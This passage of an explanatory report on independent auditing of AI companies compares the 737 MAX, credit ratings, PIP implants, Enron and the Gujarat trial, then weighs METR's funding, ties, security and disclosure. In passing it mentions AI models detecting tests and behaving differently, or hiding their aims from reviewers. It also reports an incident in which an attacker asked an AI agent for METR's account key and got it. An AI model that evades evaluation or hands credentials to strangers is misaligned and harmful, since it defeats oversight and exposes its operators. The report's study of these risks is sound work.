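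The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. Its delegation to Boeing on the 737 MAX went further, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA gave Boeing 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks in 2013, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. These included work on MCAS, new software that relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

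Some of Boeing's representatives knew of warning signs. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but only inside Boeing. The rules did not always require representatives to pass such information on to the FAA.

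In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. Under the older system, each representative had a direct contact at the FAA, but now they communicated with the agency through Boeing's managers and advisers. Apollo Research faces a similar obstacle at OpenAI, where it can interview only employees the company has approved.

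The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, so each engineer had to oversee more than 60 representatives. An international review found that the engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge Boeing's work because they had been so little involved in it. An agency that stops doing the work can therefore lose the skill to check it, which gives it more reason to delegate.

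A month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, three unions of its employees, PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, sent it a paper titled *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"*. They objected to a plan to cut direct certification work from about 40% of resources to 15%, and doubted that spot checks done long afterwards would find unsafe features. The unions had jobs to protect, but they were largely right. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process.

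In 2020, Congress passed a law that kept FAA delegation but changed its terms. The law made it illegal to interfere with the representatives' work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* reports that the FAA also had to approve representatives directly and appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with them. Congress also removed an earlier instruction to "delegate fully" certain functions to manufacturers, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

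The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for finished 737 MAX planes in 2019 and 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and gave the job back to Boeing in July 2026. Alternating was a sensible way to rebuild trust, because the comparison had a fair chance of revealing lenient checks by Boeing. But it tested only whether finished planes matched an approved design, and the fault in the MAX was in the design itself.

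An AI developer's own safety staff resemble Boeing's representatives more than METR does, since Anthropic does not pay METR's salaries. The MAX is a closer precedent for how regulators treat modified products. The FAA approved it as a new version of a 1967 plane, and the inspector general found that the agency's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. Europe's code of practice likewise lets a developer skip outside tests if a new AI model seems at least as safe as an earlier one, and a dangerous new ability could be as easy to overlook as MCAS. The comparison is weaker for the government's role, because the FAA had detailed standards, decades of accident records and the power to ground a plane, and no American agency has all of these for AI.

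### Credit ratings written into financial rules

Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. From 1975, American regulators wrote these grades into their rules. Brokers, and later banks, could hold less money in reserve against highly rated bonds, and money market funds had to hold mainly highly rated debt. Investors therefore needed the grades to comply with the rules, even if they doubted the grades were accurate. The agencies nevertheless described their grades as opinions, which helped protect them from lawsuits.

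Investors once paid credit rating agencies for ratings, but by the 1970s the agencies were charging the sellers of bonds instead. In the years before 2008, a bank selling a new mortgage security could ask several agencies how they would rate it and hire the one that offered the highest rating.

These securities were also hard to grade, because their safety depended on how many borrowers would default at the same time. Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a security loses money only if both do. The chance of a loss is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if they always happen together. The agencies underestimated how far a nationwide fall in house prices would make borrowers default together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated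 triple-A in 2006.

In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and created an office to inspect the rating agencies every year. It also asked for a study of whether a public body should assign agencies to new securities. Regulators did not adopt such a system, so sellers continued to choose and pay the agencies that rated their securities.

No American law yet treats a favourable AI review as proof of safety, though California's SB 813 would have moved in that direction by giving certified companies some legal protection. Such a law would be riskier than the old financial rules. The rating agencies at least had decades of data on ordinary company bonds, and investors could eventually see which bonds had defaulted, but AI reviewers have no comparable record. They can also repeat the agencies' mistake about independence if they all rely on the same faulty test.

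### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

Private organisations called notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices sold in the European Union, which has no central agency to approve devices. A national authority licenses each body, but a manufacturer can hire one from any member country and then sell across the whole Union. A strict authority in one country therefore cannot protect its patients from a lenient body in another.

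The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP, announced its inspections in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before each visit. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

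In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to investigate properly only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the rules, so a body could do what the law generally required and still miss a simple fraud.

A new regulation that year required surprise inspections at least once every five years, with tests of sample devices. National and European experts now jointly vet the notified bodies, but manufacturers still choose and pay them. The stricter vetting left too few bodies to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. Critics of the American FRONTIER Act fear a similar shortage of AI verifiers.

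TÜV's failure resembles the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where documented safeguards were not running. Anthropic made a mistake and disclosed it, whereas PIP lied, but the remedy is much the same, which is to have someone check the actual product or system, preferably without warning.

However, a chemist can compare silicone with a fixed standard, whereas an AI model may detect a test and behave differently. AI products also change much faster. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so one surprise inspection every five years would miss about 15 of them.

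### Company auditors after Enron

Since the 1930s, American law has required public companies to have outside accountants check their accounts. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor in that position could lose the other income as well as the audit fee if it upset its client. Enron hid debts in outside partnerships and collapsed in December 2001.

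The big accounting firms had mostly supervised each other, which gave them little reason to be harsh. At about the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a favourable review.

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system with a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine auditors or ban them from the work. Its money comes from a compulsory levy, mainly on public companies, so no single company can punish it by withholding a fee. The Act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It requires independent directors, instead of executives, to choose the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor.

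The board has not made audits reliably good. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board mostly picks risky audits to inspect, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Senior staff at KPMG also tried to cheat the inspectors by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

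Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke a reviewer's accreditation. Such a body could check whether a reviewer had read the monitoring logs, interviewed the right people and followed up on odd answers. It would have more trouble judging the reviewer's conclusion, because AI reviewers have no agreed rule on how much evidence shows that a model has no hidden aims, whereas accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue.

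An audit of accounts also covers a year that has already ended, so its findings do not go out of date the way those of an AI review can. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make a review misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of a model to go out of date fastest and audits of a company's governance to last longest. Annual inspections like those in accounting would therefore be better suited to governance questions, such as who can stop a release, than to questions about what the latest model can do.

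### The Gujarat trial

All four reforms still let the company under review pay its reviewer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested ending this practice in Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must submit an audit every year.

The old system had looked fairly strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. They could lose their certification for filing a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

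The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

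The researchers also secretly had engineers repeat some of the readings taken under the old system, to measure how honest the auditors were. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliant.

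Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of credit ratings, which compared the grades that two agencies gave the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the companies paid the other. The gap between the grades was wider when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

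About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This was probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so other factories had less reason to cut pollution.

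The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. For instance, an auditor whom a factory cannot dismiss could still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for their effect, but this comparison was not randomised.

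Applying all of the Gujarat reforms to AI would be difficult. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms that could do the same job, while AI has a handful of established reviewers with different specialities. A lottery could assign reviewers work outside their expertise, such as sending SecureBio to study deception and Apollo Research to study viruses. A central fund is easier to copy, but it would need permanent funding, whereas the researchers in Gujarat raised the money for a two-year study.

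Repeating a random sample of reviews looks more practical. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney a few days later. A second reviewer of an AI company could similarly check whether a filter was running or whether staff had followed up on an alert, provided the company kept the records and gave both reviewers the same access. But if the reviewers disagreed about whether a model might have hidden aims, they would have no comparable measurement to settle it.

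## What makes a reviewer credible

Readers of a review of an AI company can rarely repeat the work, so they have to decide whether to trust the reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a reviewer would need to be trustworthy.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

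| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What it can find | What it may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
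| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, sample logs, decision records, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Careless practice and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Full model internals and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
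| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident logs, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a determined company | New methods of evasion; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. It might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor checks a sample for itself, so it could report that it had reproduced the company's test results and that the company had followed its release procedure.

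An AAL-3 auditor would also track how the company uses its computing power, because a large secret training run would leave a lot of chip time unexplained. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need that level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Audits at higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of its developer, which the paper calls an abstraction error. For example, the public version of a chatbot may be well protected while a riskier model runs internally, or the company may loosen a filter after the auditor leaves. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms are a similar case. An AAL-1 audit of the public product would probably have found the filters working, and even an AAL-2 audit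 could have missed the gap if it did not sample those platforms.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They want AAL-1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, given enough investment.

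METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in some ways, since it lasted eleven weeks and drew on internal data and interviews. But it measured the pace of research and did not test whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. METR's embedded team could go further, although Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture would be hard to reconcile with AAL-3.

The scale is more useful for judging how easily a company could fool an auditor than how well the auditor understands the company's models. An auditor with years of unrestricted access might rule out a secret training run and still not know whether a model has dangerous aims, because nobody has a reliable test for that.

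### Who wrote and funded the proposal

Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked at OpenAI for seven years and left in 2024. He then cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched alongside the paper. According to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work. It plans some pilot audits, but it wants to shape auditing rather than become a commercial auditor.

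In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists the organisation's donors, some of whom have a stake in the subject. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with. Fathom promoted the idea of licensed verifiers, which later appeared in the FRONTIER Act. People from both organisations are among the paper's 48 authors. AVERI also receives money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and from current and former employees of frontier developers, excluding executives. Five AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage says no single donor provides most of the funding.

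Most of these donors would benefit from more auditing, which is a reason for caution about the paper's prediction that audits will encourage investment and help businesses adopt AI. The donors' interests matter less when assessing the four levels, because anyone can examine the reasoning behind them.

### Money and free access

METR depends on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from these companies' employees if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs. This change is sensible because many of these employees own shares in the companies METR reviews.

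METR is well funded despite the policy. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its part in Canary, the joint project with RAND. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, enough to pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest price. METR can therefore offend a company without worrying about how it will pay its staff.

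METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also uses these gifts for its own research and engineering. The gifts can be large. In 2026 a thief used up about $600,000 worth of credits that one developer had given METR. METR could reduce its dependence on developers by paying for whatever it uses outside its reviews.

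If a developer withdraws access to its unreleased models and internal records, METR can't buy that access elsewhere. METR has admitted softening some of its work to stay on good terms with companies, even though they don't pay METR.

METR gets some of its money from governments. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The European contract is a small part of METR's income, but it could be awkward because the AI Office may judge companies by methods that METR helped to develop, while METR works inside some of those companies with their permission.

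Brundage and colleagues accept for-profit reviewers but want no audit firm to depend heavily on one client. In other industries, concern often starts when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. The AI Safety Index graded only nine companies, so a firm that audited only those companies could hardly stay below 10%. A big accounting firm could do so easily because it has thousands of other customers, but it might also want to sell the developer consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron.

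Nonprofits avoid that temptation but need donors who stay interested. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls the present arrangements unsustainable. Its proposal is inspired by the response to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. The example is also a warning, since TÜV Rheinland later certified PIP's defective breast implants.

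A pooled fund would be one way to stop companies from paying reviewers directly, as the Gujarat trial did. Developers would pay into it according to their size, and an independent board would choose and pay the reviewers. A company could still answer slowly or provide poor data, so the board would also need power over reviewers' access. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026.

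### Shared backgrounds and beliefs

Critics of METR have focused on its social ties. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article that draws on the New York Post, lists several links to Anthropic. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI and shared a house with him. At university Barnes had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Amodei's sister, Daniela, is married to Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who founded Coefficient Giving, one of AVERI's donors.

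El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. The article also reports that some of METR's main donors have ties to effective altruism.

Some of these links are trivial. For example, The Blaze criticises METR because several of its staff came from the University of Oxford. The Blaze offers no evidence that any of the ties changed a finding. METR formally addresses conflicts of interest through a policy of reducing them where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments.

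METR has published criticism of Anthropic that a reviewer trying to protect its friends would probably have withheld. In May it found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence that risk was low, and in November it concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how fast research was accelerating.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it reviewed was low. This counts against the charge that people from this movement are likely to exaggerate the dangers of AI, though critics could cite a warning about acceleration to support it. Overall, METR's published work gives little support to either charge.

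A harder problem is that METR and Anthropic's safety staff may share mistaken assumptions if they learned to think about dangerous AI from the same few researchers. Tighter rules on donations won't fix this, but a second reviewer from a different field, such as computer security or accident investigation, might help.

Brundage and colleagues suggest more practical rules on personal ties. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. A total ban on shareholders might leave too few experts, because former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. Recent employees could help with narrow technical questions without leading the audit. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about reviewers who later take jobs at companies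 they assessed. A reviewer who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient even before getting an offer.

### Skill and numbers

METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It has grown since, but its team inside Anthropic has only six people, while the leading developers employ thousands. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes was struggling to hire enough researchers despite METR's fundraising. Developers compete for the same people and can usually pay much more.

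Brundage told Kahn that auditors could assemble "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Such a mixture would suit much of the work. An accountant can check whether the right executive approved a release and whether staff followed up on an alert, but only a machine-learning specialist can tell whether a change in training might teach a model to hide its intentions. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics, including graduate students, and accrediting auditors at several levels. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under supervision.

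More people would not solve the scientific problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less accurate as researchers move from testing a single model to a whole system or a group of agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

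Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the tests are a random sample of real use, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 dangerous responses in a million conversations. If the tests differ from real use, or the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the true rate could be higher.

A skilled reviewer needs to say clearly how little some results prove. This makes competence harder for outsiders to judge, because a careful reviewer may sound less certain than a careless one.

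### Keeping companies' secrets

A company has little reason to open its systems to a reviewer that might leak what it sees. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR itself. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing it can see its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them that they can reveal a secret through a calendar entry, or by telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model.

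Even so, METR (2026) reported in August that it had two security incidents within months of publishing these rules. In March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's model account, and got it. The attacker used up the $600,000 in credits over the next three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work involves heavy use and strange errors, and partly because nobody had to pay a bill.

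The May incident came closer to sensitive material. METR had accidentally exposed a way to query its database through a public website for viewing test transcripts. The database should have contained only material from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive output. Attackers probing METR's systems tried the faulty service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. An independent security researcher found it, and METR paid a reward. METR believes that nobody stole sensitive information in either incident.

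METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and increased its monitoring. It deserves credit for describing the mistakes in detail, but both incidents involved gaps between its rules and what was actually running, the same kind of fault that reviewers look for in developers. METR's SOC 2 Type I security certificate covers the design of its controls at one point in time. A Type II certificate would also cover whether the controls had worked over several months, which would be more reassuring to a company about to share confidential information.

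Secrecy can also make a reviewer less outspoken. METR's staff may comment on companies only when public information supports what they say. They can point out that a safety framework lacks something METR recommends, but outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to having a certain ability. The rule is reasonable because such a claim could reveal what METR has seen, but it also limits what some of the best-informed people can say in public. METR also showed its account of the security incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording.

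### What reports leave out

Readers can weigh a reviewer's funding, ties and access only if they know about them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, including some by developers, METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information, with 2 for full disclosure. The scores measured only disclosure, so a report that admitted and justified its lack of outside review could get full marks for that item.

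| Information | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Review and feedback | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the facts a sceptical reader would need most. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave any of their background. Only three covered the contract, conflicts of interest or how the company had chosen the evaluators, and these tended to discuss people hired for comparison with the AI instead of the main evaluators. No report explained what would make its findings out of date. None of the three METR reports in the sample got any points for disclosing selection, payment or conflicts.

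Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an audit card, a checklist covering the missing information: who did the work, who paid, how long the evaluators had, what they could see and who checked the result. The card need not be a separate document, and it could describe the evaluators as a group to protect their privacy.

Rules and policies did little to require such details. Of 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight required or recommended disclosure about selection, payment and similar matters, and only two did so for access and resources. The scoring was fairly crude, and practice has improved since. METR's 2026 reviews describe its access, confidentiality terms and lack of payment in some detail. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also sets out some of its policies. Still,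 a card contains only what the reviewer chooses to disclose, and somebody would have to check it.

### Convincing regulators and convincing the public

A regulator that relies on a review has to defend its decision, possibly in court, so it needs to know which standard the reviewer applied and whether another expert would reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors agree when given the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some of the work. They also think lead auditors should perhaps sign their reports, because a similar rule improved financial audits.

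Regulators also need to decide who is responsible when a review is wrong. Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for auditors who can show they followed established good practice, while the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers more broadly.

Most people will never read an audit standard, but they can more easily see whether a company pays the reviewer, whether the reviewer has ever criticised it, and whether the company could have stopped publication. METR does fairly well on these criteria, because it takes no fees and has published several findings unfavourable to Anthropic. It would satisfy a regulator less, because it holds no licence as an AI auditor and no official body inspects its reviews. A large accounting firm might have formal procedures and insurance but be paid by the company it examines.

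METR's president, Chris Painter, has described the organisation as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard. That fairly describes its purpose, but the public has no formal way to hold METR to it. Donors can stop giving and companies can withdraw access, while a citizen who thinks METR has been too soft or too alarmist can only complain. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could hear such complaints.
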